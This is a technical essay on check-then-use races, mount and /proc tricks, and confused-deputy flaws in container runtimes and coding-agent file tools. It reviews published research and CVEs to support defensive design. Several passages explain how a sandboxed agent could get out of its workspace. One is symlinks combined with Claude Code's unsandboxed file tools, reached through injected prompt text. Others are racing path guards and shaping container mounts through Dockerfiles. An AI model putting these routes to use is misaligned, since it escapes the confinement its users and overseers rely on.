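The proof treats any attempted solution as a list of calls, some of which check permission while the rest do other things, such as opening the file. If the attacker can change the tree between any two calls, they can arrange for every permission check to run on a permitted file and every other call to run on the same forbidden file. All the answers are then consistent, so further checks along the path can't detect the switch. According to the paper, the result extends to any check-then-use problem that satisfies similar assumptions.

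Dropping either of the first two assumptions makes a fix possible. A program can temporarily give up its extra rights and let the kernel check the permission as part of `open`, or the kernel can offer a new option for the purpose. Dean and Hu rejected both because they wanted a fix that would work unchanged on every Unix system. The calls for giving up rights behave differently across systems and can fail silently.

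They targeted the third assumption instead. In their scheme the program calls `access` and `open` once, then repeats the pair *k* more times, checking each time that it has opened the same file. An attacker has to win 2*k* + 1 races in a row. If the races are independent and the attacker wins each with probability *p*, the chance of winning them all is about *p*^(2*k*+1). The highest *p* they measured was roughly 0.1, so with *k* = 7 the attacker would win all 15 races about once in 10¹⁵ attempts. The program's extra work grows only in proportion to *k*.

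To test the formula, they built a version in which races were artificially easy to win. On Linux, attacks on the plain sequence succeeded 99,992 times in 100,000. One extra round reduced that to 43,479, and five rounds to 550. They called the independence assumption "obviously not realistic" and said the main danger was an attacker who stays in step with the program and wins almost every race. They recommended random delays to prevent that.

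Borisov, Johnson and colleagues replied a year later in a paper with the same main title, *Fixing Races for Fun and Profit* (2005). They accepted the mathematics but rejected the estimate of *p*, showing that an attacker could win nearly every race even with the random delays in place. They also devised and defeated a stronger variant in which the program chose the order of its calls at random. Their successes per 100 trials were as follows.

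| Defence | FreeBSD | Linux | Solaris |
|---|---|---|---|
| *k* = 7, the recommended setting | 92 | 98 | 100 |
| *k* = 100 | 100 | 22 | 83 |
| *k* = 100, random order of calls | 88 | 19 | 77 |

Even the weaker results are damaging. With *k* = 100 the attacker has to win 201 races in a row. If the races were independent, succeeding in 22% of trials would require a probability *p* above 0.99 of winning each one. Repeating the checks compounds the difficulty of a single race, but here each race was very easy to win. Hu later wrote that the reply had "beautifully and thoroughly demolished" the scheme, and that the theory was still valid but rested on an assumption about how often attackers lose.

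Tsafrir and colleagues tried to restore that assumption. The original scheme resolved the whole path in every round, and the attacker chose the path. In their version, the program walks the path itself and finishes all the repeated checks on one component before moving to the next. Each check involves a single name, so the attacker no longer controls how long it takes. They say the scheme assumes that attackers cannot systematically slow the program down while it works this way.

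The authors tested the repair under conditions much worse than a real program would face. The defending program announced each step to the attacker in advance, and the machines had several processors, so attackers could act at any time. The attacker's best chance of winning a round was still about 6%. If a round takes time *t* and the attacker wins it with probability *p*, winning *k* rounds in a row takes an expected *t*/*p*ᵏ. On the most vulnerable of five machines, the expected time was a little over a month for *k* = 7, two and a half years for *k* = 8 and 53 years for *k* = 9. With files on a network drive, some machines became more vulnerable and others less, and an attack on the most vulnerable would take about ten months at *k* = 9. The authors say these measurements do not prove the method robust.

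The defense lasted about a year before Cai, Gui and Johnson (2009) broke it. The same attack also broke a kernel detector, published in 2003, that suspended processes when they seemed to interfere with another program's file operations. Cai, Gui and Johnson argue that any such detector either needs a model of the program it protects or protects it imperfectly. They advise programmers to use methods with a security proof.

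The dispute is evidence against defences that depend on estimating the attacker's skill. In both rounds the defenders measured the best attack they could devise and added a wide margin, but a better attack defeated them. Solutions that remove the race fared better. Borisov and colleagues recommended starting a helper process that permanently gives up the extra rights, opens the file as the ordinary user and passes the descriptor back. On Linux this took 135 microseconds, compared with 30 for seven rounds of repeated checks and 3 for the unsafe original. Tsafrir and colleagues objected that neither giving up rights nor passing descriptors is fully portable. They also noted that their own path walk could avoid relying on probability if the program read each component's ownership and permissions from an open descriptor and made the access decision itself.

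The need for portability, which ruled out the simplest solutions in 2004, matters less for coding agents because their sandboxes already depend on features specific to Linux or macOS. A file tool can apply the helper-process idea by opening files from inside the agent's sandbox, where the kernel enforces the limit as part of opening the file.

### What retries do to a small chance

If an attacker's tries are independent and each wins the race with the same small chance *p*, the chance of winning at least once in *n* tries is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, the formula given earlier. If *p* is 0.001, for example, the attacker has a 63% chance of winning at least once in 1,000 tries and a 99% chance in about 4,600. For any small *p*, reaching 99% takes roughly 4.6/*p* tries, so if a defense cuts *p* to a tenth, the attacker needs ten times as many.

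Dean and Hu measured how often their attack program won the plain `access` and `open` race on four machines. Applying the formula to their counts gives the last column.

| Machine | Successes | Tries for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Linux, one processor | 1 in 1,500,000 | about 6.9 million |
| FreeBSD, one processor | 14 in 1,000,000 | about 329,000 |
| SunOS, one processor, early 1990s | 1,316 in 1,000,000 | about 3,500 |
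| Solaris, two processors | 117,573 in 1,000,000 | 37 |

The SunOS machine's figure is close to the illustrative value of 0.001. The machine took about 56 hours to make a million tries, so 3,500 would take about 12 minutes. The Linux figure is based on a single success, so it could easily be off by a large factor.

The number of processors matters most. On a single processor, a program usually runs for tens of milliseconds before another gets a turn, long enough to finish both the check and the open. With two processors, the attacker's program can run at the same time as the program it is attacking. Almost every laptop and server now has several cores, so the Solaris row is the better guide to current machines. However, all four rows come from an attack that Borisov and colleagues soon surpassed.

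The length of the gap is a poor guide to *p*, so a gap of a few microseconds isn't necessarily too short to matter. In Wei and Pu's tests, the gap in rpm took up about 4% of its running time, yet an average of 85 out of 100 attacks succeeded. The program started other processes during the gap, which let the attacker's process run and made the gap longer. When vi saved a large file, the gap took up a larger share of the time, but only 8% of attacks succeeded for a 500-kilobyte file and 4% for a two-megabyte one.

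If the independence assumption fails, an attacker may need fewer or more tries than the formula predicts. An attacker who learns from each failure has a rising *p* and needs fewer. More may be needed when the outcome depends on something that stays the same across tries, such as how a machine is set up. If half of all machines are immune and the other half have a *p* of 0.002, the average is still 0.001, but a thousand tries on a randomly chosen machine have only a 43% chance of at least one success, and no number of tries raises that above 50%.

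An attacker who keeps trying will eventually succeed, even if the tries are not independent, as long as each try has at least some fixed chance *ε* above zero of succeeding after all the earlier ones have failed. The probability that *n* tries all fail is then at most (1 − *ε*)ⁿ, which shrinks towards zero as *n* grows. On an immune machine there is no such *ε*, so a defender who wants to stop a patient attacker has to make success impossible, not just rare.

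### Does a check-then-use guard have to fail?

The argument that the check must eventually fail assumes that the check and the use look up the path separately, that the agent can write to a directory on the path in the meantime, and that retrying takes little effort. If each try has a nonzero chance of success, the conclusion follows from the arithmetic above. All three premises hold by default for a path guard if a shell that isn't paused during the operation can also change the workspace. This includes the MCP file servers of the previous section. Research on agents has given these races little attention. Rashidi assigned only two of 39 papers to check-to-use races and found that researchers treat them separately from MCP threats, although both involve a program acting on a state it validated earlier.

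But "must fail" is too strong for check-then-use guards in general, because a designer can remove any of the premises. The designer can remove the first by having the kernel test containment during the same path walk that opens the file, as `openat2` can do. Removing either of the others means restricting the agent instead of changing the guard.

**Pausing the agent.** If every process that can change the workspace stops before the check and resumes after the open, the second walk leads to the same file as the first. Pausing the model alone is not enough, because a development server or script it started earlier may still be running. For a single file the pause can be very short, since the descriptor keeps referring to the same file once it is open. A search or backup that checks thousands of paths has to keep those processes paused throughout, or pause them again for each file. Suspending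 only the processes that appear to interfere would be less disruptive, but Cai and colleagues defeated a kernel detector that did this. An agent that has only file tools, and whose host program handles one request at a time, is in effect already paused, provided that nothing else writes to its workspace.

Forbidding symlinks in the workspace leaves far fewer ways for a path to lead outside it. The ban has to cover links in downloaded repositories as well as those the agent creates, and the kernel has to enforce it, because the results of a scan for links can go out of date. The ban also has to cover hard links. In Bishop and Dilger's first example, the attacker replaces the checked file with a hard link to a protected one. Package managers and build tools routinely create symlinks, so the ban would break projects that depend on those links.

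**Working on a fixed copy.** A trusted program can check and read a copy that the agent cannot write to, which makes the environmental condition false. This suits backups, code review and scanning, but it suits editing less well because someone has to merge the edits back into a tree that may have changed in the meantime. The copying also has to be safe. The `cp` race in the uutils audit occurred in this step, when the tool checked a source file and then opened it by path. A filesystem snapshot taken at a single moment avoids this race, but not every filesystem supports snapshots.

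Limiting retries after a failure keeps *n*, the number of tries, small. If each try succeeds with a probability *p* of 0.001, an agent that gets ten tries has about a 1% chance of success. Failed tries are hard to count, because a lost race often looks like ordinary work. The guard may refuse a path, as it does many times a day for innocent reasons, or the tool may open a permitted file and report success. Dean and Hu had the same trouble from the attacker's side, because many different orders of events made the program behave identically. A limit strict enough to catch these attempts therefore also interrupts harmless work. The limit also has to apply across sessions. Ten thousand sessions with ten tries each amount to 100,000 tries, and at the same *p* about a hundred of them would succeed. A limit helps only while *p* is small. At the success rates that Borisov and colleagues reached against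 the recommended setting, the first try is usually enough.

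## When mounts change what a path means

In the races described so far, someone changes a directory entry by replacing a directory with a symlink or renaming a file. A mount can redirect a path without changing any directory entry in the workspace.

### One path, several files

Suppose an administrator bind-mounts Ana's `letters` directory onto `project/data`. The old `data`, inode 510, still exists underneath, but the path now leads to inode 600, and `/home/ana/project/data/tax.txt` opens her tax file. A path guard cannot detect this because the path contains no symlinks, so canonicalisation returns it unchanged, and it begins with the components of the workspace path. Comparing inodes while climbing through `..` also fails, because `..` at the top of a mount leads to the directory that holds the mount point. The climb therefore goes from 600 to 500, which is the workspace. This access is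 acceptable if the administrator meant to give the agent the letters, but the guard cannot determine that from the path.

A mount can also cover a single file. The covered file still exists, and a program that opened it earlier keeps reading it. Any program that opens the path after the mount gets the mounted file instead.

With separate mount namespaces, the file or directory a path refers to depends on which process resolves it. If Ana runs her agent in a container and mounts her project there as `/work`, that path leads to her project inside the container but may lead somewhere else, or not exist, on the host.

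| Path | Process on the host | Process in the container |
|---|---|---|
| `/home/ana/project/notes.txt` | inode 501 | no such file |
| `/work/notes.txt` | no such file | inode 501 |
| `/etc/hosts` | the host's file | the container's own file |

The file a path refers to depends on the mounts of the process using it. If a guard runs on the host and the agent runs in the container, the same path can refer to a different file for each.

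### A rename that defeated a bind mount

Bind mounts can also confine processes. If a container can reach a disk only through a bind mount of one directory, `..` stops at the top of that mount, and the rest of the disk has no path in the container. The kernel used to rely on the assumption that any directory a process reaches through the mount stays below the mount's top.

A rename can make that false. Biederman (2015) explained in *vfs*, a proposed kernel patch, that someone could move a directory out of the mounted tree, and that programs working below that directory could then climb to the real root of the filesystem because their way up no longer passed the top of the mount. NVD's *CVE-2015-2925 Detail* lists the flaw for kernels before 4.2.4. Linux refuses to rename a file from one mount to another, so the rename has to come from a process that reaches both places through a single wider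 mount, such as a process on the host. Ana could have caused it without any hostile intent, by tidying her folders.

Biederman first proposed marking such mounts as violated and detaching them, but Linux adopted a more limited version. After each `..` step inside a bind mount, the kernel checks that the directory it has reached is still below the mount's top. If it isn't, the kernel reports that no such file exists. Biederman compares `..` in such a place to division by zero, since it has no useful meaning. The process can still go down from its current directory but not up. The kernel checks after the step so that a rename cannot happen between the check and the step.

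### /proc and its magic links

`/proc` is a filesystem whose contents the kernel generates on request instead of storing on disk. It includes a numbered directory for each running process. *Strict Path Safety (for procfs)*, from the documentation of libpathrs, a library for opening files safely, lists three uses for `/proc`: reading facts about processes and the system, changing settings by writing to it, and using its links for some file operations that Linux offers in no other way.

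Those links are the magic links. Each process has, for example, one to the program it is running and one to every file it has open. They look like symlinks in a directory listing, and a program can read a path from them. But when a program opens one, the kernel ignores that path and goes directly to the object. An ordinary symlink works only if the process can reach its target by a path, whereas a magic link can lead out of a container to a file that has no path inside it.

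The text of a magic link is also unreliable. It shows the kernel's current path for the file, and someone may rename the file a moment later. The libpathrs documentation warns programmers not to open files or grant access based on this text.

Container runtimes hide parts of `/proc` because the host and its containers share one kernel. Some files in `/proc` reveal information about the whole machine, and others change how the kernel behaves for everyone on it. The kernel protects these files with ordinary permissions, which often let the administrator, user ID 0, write to them. Whether a container's administrator can do so depends on user namespaces, a Linux feature that translates user IDs. A user namespace can map ID 0 in the container to ID 100000 on the host, for example, an account with no special rights. Without one, the container's ID 0 is also the host's ID 0, and Brauner (2019),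 in *Runtimes And the Curse of the Privileged Container*, calls such a container privileged. By that definition, Docker's containers were privileged by default, even without Docker's `--privileged` option, which adds further rights.

For privileged containers, the runtime has to keep the administrator inside away from the dangerous files by other means. It mounts some of them read-only and mounts something harmless over others, so the protection depends on how well the runtime controls what it mounts and where.

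### The link to the runtime's own program

runc is the program that creates containers for Docker, Podman, Kubernetes and others. It also starts new processes in containers that are already running, and for that it has to enter the container while it still has the host's administrator rights. runc's developers assumed that this was safe for runc's own program file, which lies on the host and has no path in the container.

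A hostile container could use a magic link, the one to the program that a process is running, to reach the runc file on the host and overwrite it. Whatever the attacker had written there would later run as the host's administrator. According to *CVE-2019-5736* (Sarai, 2019), an advisory by one of runc's maintainers, the attack required a user to run a command (any command) as root in a container that was made from the attacker's image or that the attacker had previously been able to write to. The default policy of AppArmor, a Linux security module, did not stop the attack, but a correctly configured user namespace did, because the container's administrator then had no permission to write to the host's file.

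The fix kept the magic link but changed the file it leads to. Ubuntu's *runC / docker.io privileged container escape (CVE-2019-5736)* (2019) describes how runc copies itself into an in-memory file, seals the copy against changes and runs from it. A hostile write then reaches the sealed copy and fails. The copy uses some memory for a few hundred milliseconds, according to runc's documentation, and runc still makes one in some configurations.

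### Staying inside the tree, or reaching the right file

*Path Safety “in the Trenches”* (Sarai, 2026) separates two properties that programmers tend to treat as one. Regular path safety means an operation stays inside a given tree, even if someone moves a component of the path or replaces it with a symlink. Strict path safety means the operation reaches exactly the intended file.

Regular safety requires the program to reach a file inside the tree, while strict safety requires it to reach the intended file. If the tree contains more than one file, a program can reach the wrong one and still satisfy regular safety. It can also satisfy strict safety without regular safety when the intended file is outside the tree, as the target of a magic link often is.

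The weaker property is enough for most files. If a file tool tries to open Ana's `notes.txt` and a switched link takes it to `input.csv`, the agent has gained nothing, since it could already have put any text it liked into `notes.txt`. In the talk that accompanied these slides, Sarai makes the same argument for containers, saying that whoever controls the whole tree controls the contents of every file in it, so it hardly matters which file the runtime gets.

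The argument fails in `/proc` because the kernel, not the attacker, determines what each file does. Before runc starts a program in a container, it writes the name of an AppArmor profile to a file in `/proc`, and the kernel then applies that profile to the program. If the path instead leads to another file in `/proc` that accepts writes and ignores them, runc's write stays inside `/proc` and succeeds, but the program starts with no profile.

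runc's own history contains this mistake. Two flaws from 2019 had let an attacker substitute a dummy file for the real one, and the remedy was to check that the file belonged to a genuine `/proc` filesystem. In the notation above, that is a test of *r* ∈ *T*. Sarai and others knew that it was incomplete and had discussed the gap at conferences, but someone reported the resulting flaw before the better remedy was ready.

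### The runc flaws of November 2025

*runc container breakouts via procfs writes* (Sarai, 2025) announced three vulnerabilities, including the one from that report, and each had a severity of 7.3 out of 10.

| Flaw | What runc assumed | What could change | What the fix did |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-31133 | The container's null device, which runc mounts over files in `/proc` to hide them, is really the null device | A symlink to a file in `/proc` could take its place, and runc would mount that file writable | runc checks the identity of the device and mounts it through an open descriptor |
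| CVE-2025-52565 | The path of the container's terminal still leads to that terminal when runc mounts it as the console | A symlink could take its place, with the same result | runc gets the terminal from the kernel through a descriptor instead of a path |
| CVE-2025-52881 | A file on a genuine `/proc` is the file that runc meant to write | Mounts could lead the path to a different file on a genuine `/proc` | runc writes through a handle on `/proc` designed to resist other processes' mounts |

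Sarai classes the null-device and terminal flaws as failures of regular path safety because a swapped symlink caused them, but they don't fit that class neatly. Both happened after runc had switched to the container's root directory, so runc could not mount the host's ordinary files by mistake, and its walk never left the container's tree. The harm was possible because that tree includes `/proc`. Since staying inside the tree was not enough here either, the fix checks which object runc has opened.

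The null-device flaw had a variant that resembles the mistake in Anthropic's file server, where an error handler for missing files turned a refusal into an approval. According to GitLab's copy of the advisory, runc ignored "does not exist" errors when it hid files, because a configuration may list files that a particular kernel lacks. The developers had not considered that the null device itself might be missing, in which case runc carried on without hiding anything.

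For interim protection, Sarai mostly advised using user namespaces or not running as root in the container. AppArmor and SELinux, another Linux security module, seemed to partly mitigate some of the flaws, but they were unreliable because CVE-2025-52881 could prevent runc from applying their labels. Two other runtimes, crun and youki, appeared to have similar flaws, as did LXC. LXC's developers do not treat such cases as vulnerabilities because they consider any container without a user namespace insecure.

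The repair took more than 20 patches. OSV's *GHSA-cgrx-mc8f-2prm* lists among them a function that verifies the inode of an opened file and a safer way to write AppArmor labels. When many renames or mounts happen at once, the kernel may abandon a confined walk, and the program then has to try again. At first runc gave up after 32 attempts, which was too few. Sarai estimated a worst-case failure rate of about 3%, based on a test that kept all 16 cores of a laptop busy renaming files. Allowing more retries brought the rate close to zero.

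Moving a large program away from paths is slow, and a single leftover can matter. In April 2026 an unreleased Anthropic model found that a few of runc's setup steps still used plain path strings. Anthropic's *ANT-2026-N6TD9MF6 · opencontainers/runc* describes the flaw, now listed as CVE-2026-41579. libpathrs' *avoidable vulnerabilities* lists 19 problems of the ordinary kind since 2014, four of them with 2026 numbers, and its maintainers expect the full list would be much longer. Sarai's slides name only three of the strict kind, all in runc.

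### Taking mounts out of the walk

A program can use an option of the `openat2` call to make the kernel refuse any path lookup that crosses a mount. *Restricting path name lookup with openat2()* (Corbet, 2019) explains that this includes bind mounts. The option makes opening ordinary files in `/proc` strictly safe. The program opens `/proc`, confirms that the descriptor refers to the top directory of a genuine `/proc`, and then uses `openat2` with this option to open the file from that descriptor. The call fails if someone has mounted anything over a component of the path.

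The option to refuse to cross mounts is too blunt as a general rule for workspaces. A reader of Corbet's article objected that people use mounts for many purposes and that refusing to cross them would break working systems. Sarai agreed that programs should use the option only for a specific reason, and said that libpathrs did not use it for ordinary paths. If Ana keeps `data` on a second disk, a file tool using this option could not open `input.csv`.

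It also fails for magic links, whose targets almost always lie on another mount. The program has to allow the crossing but still make sure that the link itself is genuine, because Linux lets a mount cover a link as well as a file. Checking that nothing covers the link and then following it is check-then-use again, since anyone who can change the mounts can cover the link between the two steps.

The remedy is a copy of `/proc` that nobody else can mount on. Older mount calls attach a filesystem to a path at once, and from then on other processes with the necessary rights can mount over its contents. Newer calls, available since Linux 5.2, return a handle on a mount that has no place in the directory tree. Sarai, in *how can we make procfs safe*, notes that even an administrator in another mount namespace cannot mount anything into it. A program can then open a magic link safely as follows:

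1. Create a new `/proc` mount, or clone the existing one, and keep it only as a handle.
2. If it is a clone, confirm from the handle that it is a genuine `/proc`.
3. Open the directory that contains the link, starting from the handle and refusing to cross mounts.
4. Check that nothing covers the link. A clone may have inherited a mount from the original.
5. Follow the link.

The check in step 4 stays valid because no other process can change the private copy afterwards. However, creating such a copy usually requires administrator rights, which a container runtime has but an ordinary file tool may not.

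A handle to a detached mount does not confine every path lookup made through it. On the kernel mailing list in November 2025, Sarai explained that a detached mount stops `..` from climbing out, probably even when someone renames directories, but that an absolute path or an absolute symlink still starts from the process's own root. Blocking all symlinks would stop the absolute ones, but it would also reject every other path that contains a symlink. In a rough count on Sarai's own system, about 15% of paths contained one. The program would still have to make sure it never passes an absolute path.

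Since Linux 6.12, the kernel has blocked most attempts to mount over magic links, which removes part of the problem. Sarai would like it to block all of them. Programs such as runc still need the private copy, because some of these mounts are still allowed and because the programs must also run on older kernels.

### A safer call and a policy that goes by names

In the 2026 slides, Sarai describes a side effect of the switch to private copies of `/proc`. When a program opens a file, AppArmor works out a path for it and looks for a rule that matches that path. Its policy for these containers, which ran inside LXC containers, allowed writes to certain network settings under `/proc/sys` and forbade most writes under `/sys`, a separate filesystem that describes the machine's devices.

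A private `/proc` has no place in the directory tree, so AppArmor built the path from the top of the mount. A file normally at `/proc/sys/…` appeared to be at `/sys/…` and matched the rule for the filesystem at `/sys`, so AppArmor refused a write that the policy was meant to allow. Sarai got the same refusal with a temporary filesystem that contained only a directory called `sys`.

runc had reached exactly the right file in the safest available way. The policy still needed a name for that file, and the safer call had removed the only name that its authors had planned for. Anyone who moves a program from paths to handles therefore has to check the path-based policies around it as well. In Sarai's case the mismatch at least produced a visible error.

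### Who can mount

An agent that runs as an ordinary user cannot change the host's mounts, because Linux reserves that for processes with administrator rights over the mount namespace. Ana's agent runs under her own user ID in a sandbox that gives it no such rights, so the private copy of `/proc` protects against an attack that the agent cannot carry out by itself. The main exceptions are an agent that runs as root in a container with the right to mount, and one that can create a user namespace and mount there. The second agent's mounts affect only processes in its own namespace, but that includes any trusted program that enters it.

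More often, a privileged program does the mounting for someone else. Audiences regularly ask Sarai why this matters if only root can mount. Sarai answers that every volume in a container's configuration is a mount, and that Docker, Podman and Kubernetes let ordinary users configure volumes. All three flaws of November 2025 required a container with custom mounts, and CNCF's *runc container breakout vulnerabilities* (2025) notes that a Dockerfile, the text file from which Docker builds an image, can request them too. Coding agents routinely edit such files. If the user or an automated build service then runs the build with an unpatched runc, the agent has influenced the mounts without any privileges of its own. The 2019 flaw did not require any influence over mounts, only root in a privileged container and a user who ran a command there.

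Someone who lets an agent write container configurations should therefore review the mounts in them, keep the agent away from the service that starts containers, and use user namespaces, which most people still did not use in January 2026. *Path Safety in the Trenches* (Sarai, 2025) describes attacks on container runtimes as often being confused-deputy attacks, in which an attacker with few privileges gets a highly privileged program to act for them. Other highly privileged programs can be exploited the same way.

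## Trusted helpers that follow names chosen by the confined program

A confused deputy is a program with wide rights that acts on a name supplied by someone with narrower rights. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) introduced the term with a "nearly true" story about a compiler at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. The compiler recorded usage statistics in a file in its home directory, so the operating system let it write to any file there. Users could name a file to receive debugging output, and one user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system let the compiler open the file because the compiler had permission, and the debugging output overwrote the billing records.

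The name in the story led exactly where a reader would expect, with no symlink or race involved, so perfect path resolution would not have helped.

Checking names in the compiler would not have helped much either. Users had good reasons to send output to other directories, and someone with legitimate rights in the compiler's own directory might want output there. A rule protecting only the billing file would have missed other sensitive files, and someone would have had to extend it for each new one. Hardy points out that the code was correct until someone gave the compiler the extra permission.

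In Hardy's analysis, the compiler had authority from two sources, the user who ran it and its own special permission, and had no way to specify which one to use for a given file. Tymshare added a system call for choosing between them, but some programs soon needed more than two. Hardy came to prefer capabilities, which are references that both identify a file and authorise the holder to use it. A user would pass the compiler a capability for the output file, but could not pass one for the billing file without already having it. An open file descriptor on Unix works in much the same way.

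### Why the agent's own limits are not enough

When a helper writes to a file that the agent named, the kernel checks whether the helper may write to that file, because the helper made the request. Confinement requires that the agent also be allowed to write to it. If the helper may write to files that the agent may not, a write can pass the kernel's check and still be an escape, even though every operation by the agent itself stayed within its limits.

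Lampson's rule requires that any untrusted program called by a confined program be confined too. It does not cover the helpers discussed here, because they are trusted. A helper may deserve that trust in the sense that its developers meant no harm and its code does what they intended.

A helper can refuse names that lie outside the workspace, which Hardy's compiler could not sensibly do. Symlinks weaken that defence because the kernel lets a program create a symlink to a file that the program may not open. A confined program can therefore give such a file a name inside the workspace.

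### Two limits in Claude Code

Claude Code's built-in file tools run outside the sandbox that confines its shell commands. NVD's *CVE-2026-39861 Detail* describes a flaw that arose from this split. In versions before 2.1.64, a sandboxed command could create a symlink in the workspace that pointed outside it. If Claude Code later wrote to a path that included the symlink, the application wrote outside the workspace without asking the user.

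The kernel would have stopped the command from writing through its own link, and the application would not have written outside the workspace without that link. Together, the two processes could write to arbitrary locations, which could lead to code running outside the sandbox.

NVD classes the flaw as path traversal and symlink following, not as a race. The link can be in place long before the write, so a faster check would not have helped. To exploit the flaw reliably, an attacker had to get untrusted text into the model's context, where it could prompt the model to run the sandboxed command.

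The severity is less clear. OSV's *GHSA-vp62-r36r-9xqp* (2026) scores the flaw 10.0, the maximum, under version 3.1 of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) and 7.7 under version 4.0. The 3.1 score is for an attack that needs no user involvement and has effects beyond the vulnerable program. The 4.0 score is for an attack that needs special preconditions and passive user involvement, which fits the description of the flaw better. MITRE's *CVE-2026-39861* (2026) includes an assessment by CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, which knew of no exploitation on the day after NVD published the flaw.

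Anthropic fixed the flaw in version 2.1.64, and installations with automatic updates received the fix. The advisory does not specify whether the new version blocks such links or checks them when the application writes.

GitLab's *CVE-2026-55607* (2026) describes a related flaw, rated 8.8, in how Claude Code handled worktrees (extra working directories that Git attaches to a repository). If a user ran Claude Code on a malicious repository, an attacker could use confusion over Git's directories, combined with symlinks, to overwrite files in the user's home directory and run code outside the sandbox. Version 2.1.163 fixed the flaw, which had been present since 2.1.38.

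### The container record

Containers had the same structure years earlier. A process in the container controls part of a directory tree, and a program on the host, usually running with administrator rights, follows paths through it. The table covers three well-documented helpers and runc.

| Year | Helper | Wrong assumption | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Kubernetes subPath (CVE-2017-1002101) | A path below a volume leads to a file in that volume | Open each component without following symlinks, then mount the opened file |
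| 2019 | `docker cp` (CVE-2018-15664) | A path resolved inside the container still leads there when Docker uses it | Docker 18.09.7 |
| 2021 | runc (CVE-2021-30465) | A mount target stays inside the container after the check | Validate the mount destination |
| 2021 | Kubernetes subPath (CVE-2021-25741) | The mount tool uses the file that Kubernetes opened | Stop the tool from turning the reference back into a path |
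| 2024 | NVIDIA Container Toolkit (CVE-2024-0132) | Files from the container do not change between check and use | Restrict symlinks as mount sources |
| 2025 | NVIDIA Container Toolkit (CVE-2025-23359) | Restricting symlinks is enough | Stop mounting the container's compatibility libraries by default |

Kubernetes runs containers across many machines, and a program called the kubelet manages the containers on each machine. Users can give a container a volume, which is a directory stored outside the container, or use the subPath option to give it only part of one. The kubelet used to append the subpath to the volume's path on the host and pass the result on for mounting. If a container had put a symlink at that path, the mount followed the symlink in the host's filesystem.

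Kubernetes (2018) describes how its security team arrived at a fix. The simplest design checked the resolved path and passed it on, which left a TOCTOU race. The team also considered making the mount from inside a chroot, a restricted environment with a different root directory. This would have prevented symlinks from leading out of the volume, but it was too hard to implement on every system that Kubernetes supports. Another design made the mount and then checked its source, which proved difficult because different kinds of volume report their source differently.

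In the design the team adopted, the kubelet starts at the volume and opens the path one component at a time, refusing symlinks. It then uses the opened file's magic link to bind-mount the file in its own working directory, and gives that mount to the container runtime. After that, changes to the original path cannot change which file is mounted.

The flaw came back three years later. Voznika and Poppe (2021), in *Exploring Container Security*, explain that the kubelet opened and checked the right file, but the standard `mount` program resolved the magic link to an ordinary path by default. The kernel then walked that path again, which defeated the kubelet's check. The fix was an option that stops `mount` from canonicalising the path it receives. Cullen (2021), in *CVE-2021-25741*, rates the flaw as high severity and lists fixes for four release lines, from 1.19.15 to 1.22.2.

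`docker cp` copies files between a container and the host. Sarai (2019), in *CVE-2018-15664*, describes a Docker function that resolved a path as if from inside the container. Docker later used the result on the host as root. Another developer had already mentioned that an attack might be possible between these two steps, but they thought then that the interval was too short to exploit. Sarai reports a success rate below 1%.

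Docker used a chroot when it unpacked files into a container, but the new root was the destination's parent directory. The container controlled that directory, so the chroot gave no protection. Ubuntu's *CVE-2018-15664* (2019) attributes the flaw to archive operations that ran neither on a frozen filesystem nor from within a chroot.

*CVE-2021-30465* (Sarai, 2021) describes a runc flaw that could put a mount in the wrong place. While runc was preparing a mount inside a volume, another container sharing that volume could change the path. By itself, the misplaced mount did not help an attacker, because it appeared only in the new container's mount namespace. It became dangerous with orchestrators such as Kubernetes, which manage further volumes on the user's behalf. AppArmor, SELinux and user namespaces could limit the damage but did not block the attack.

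NVIDIA's toolkit gives containers access to graphics processors. According to NVD's *CVE-2024-0132 Detail* (2024), versions up to 1.16.1 had a TOCTOU race in their default configuration that could let a crafted container image access the host's files. *CVE-2025-23359* (Yupeng, 2025) reports that the fix restricted mounts whose source was a symlink, but that an attacker could bypass the restriction using shared volumes and a race. The flaw was in a step that took compatibility libraries from a directory in the container and mounted them where the container's programs look for libraries.

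The second repair removed that step from the default configuration. MITRE's *CVE-2025-23359* (2025), which gives a severity of 8.3, warns that the change may affect applications that rely on the step. Users can turn the step back on, but then they lose the protection.

### New cases in 2026

Flatpak distributes Linux desktop applications and runs them in sandboxes. An application can ask a portal, a trusted helper outside the sandbox, to do things that the application cannot. *4 security fixes in Flatpak, including critical CVE-2026-34078* (Solar Designer, 2026) reproduces an April advisory about paths that an application asks the portal to make available in a sandbox. The portal accepted symlinks that the application controlled, and Flatpak mounted whatever host path they led to. Every Flatpak application could therefore read and write files on the host and run code there. Version 1.16.4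 fixed this, and 1.16.5 fixed problems that the first fix had caused.

Another flaw fixed in the same release let applications delete files on the host. Flatpak removed outdated cache files without properly checking that the path, which the application controlled, was in the cache directory.

In August, *Flatpak 1.18.1 fixes multiple vulnerabilities* (McVittie, 2026) announced ten more fixes, eight of them for flaws involving links or path traversal. One flaw gave an application full read and write access to the host's filesystem through symlinks in its data directories. The Flatpak team believes all older versions have that flaw, including those with the April fix.

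`docker cp` had new flaws too. OSV's *GHSA-vp62-88p7-qqf5* (2026) describes a race that let a process in a container make Docker create empty files anywhere on the host as root. While preparing a copy, Docker resolved the path of a mount point inside the container, then created a file or directory there if none existed. The process could change the path between those two steps. The flaw was rated 6.1 in severity and could be exploited only when someone on the host started a copy. OSV's *CVE-2026-42306* (2026) covers a related race, rated 7.2, that could redirect the mount itself. Docker Engine 29.5.1 fixed it.

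Docker now creates mount points through an open handle on the container's root directory. It uses the Go language's `os.Root`, which blocks symlinks that lead out of that directory, so changing the path after it is first resolved can no longer take the operation outside the container's tree.

Docker's code for unpacking archives also repeated an old mistake. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-17106*, it checked each entry's destination as text, while the operating system followed links that the archive itself had created. Imperva's *CopyEscape* reports that the copy command in Docker Sandboxes, where coding agents can run, had the same flaw until version 0.38.0.

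### Why the fixes came back

Many of these repairs addressed one lookup but left other code handling paths as text. NVIDIA's 2024 fix restricted one kind of mount source but left a race. `docker cp` had security bugs in 2014, 2018 and 2026, and the 2026 races occurred while it was preparing mounts, not while it was opening the file to be copied.

The Kubernetes developers, by contrast, did switch to a handle to an open file. Their fix failed because another program accepted paths and converted the handle into a path. A handle protects an operation only if every program up to the final system call keeps using it as a handle.

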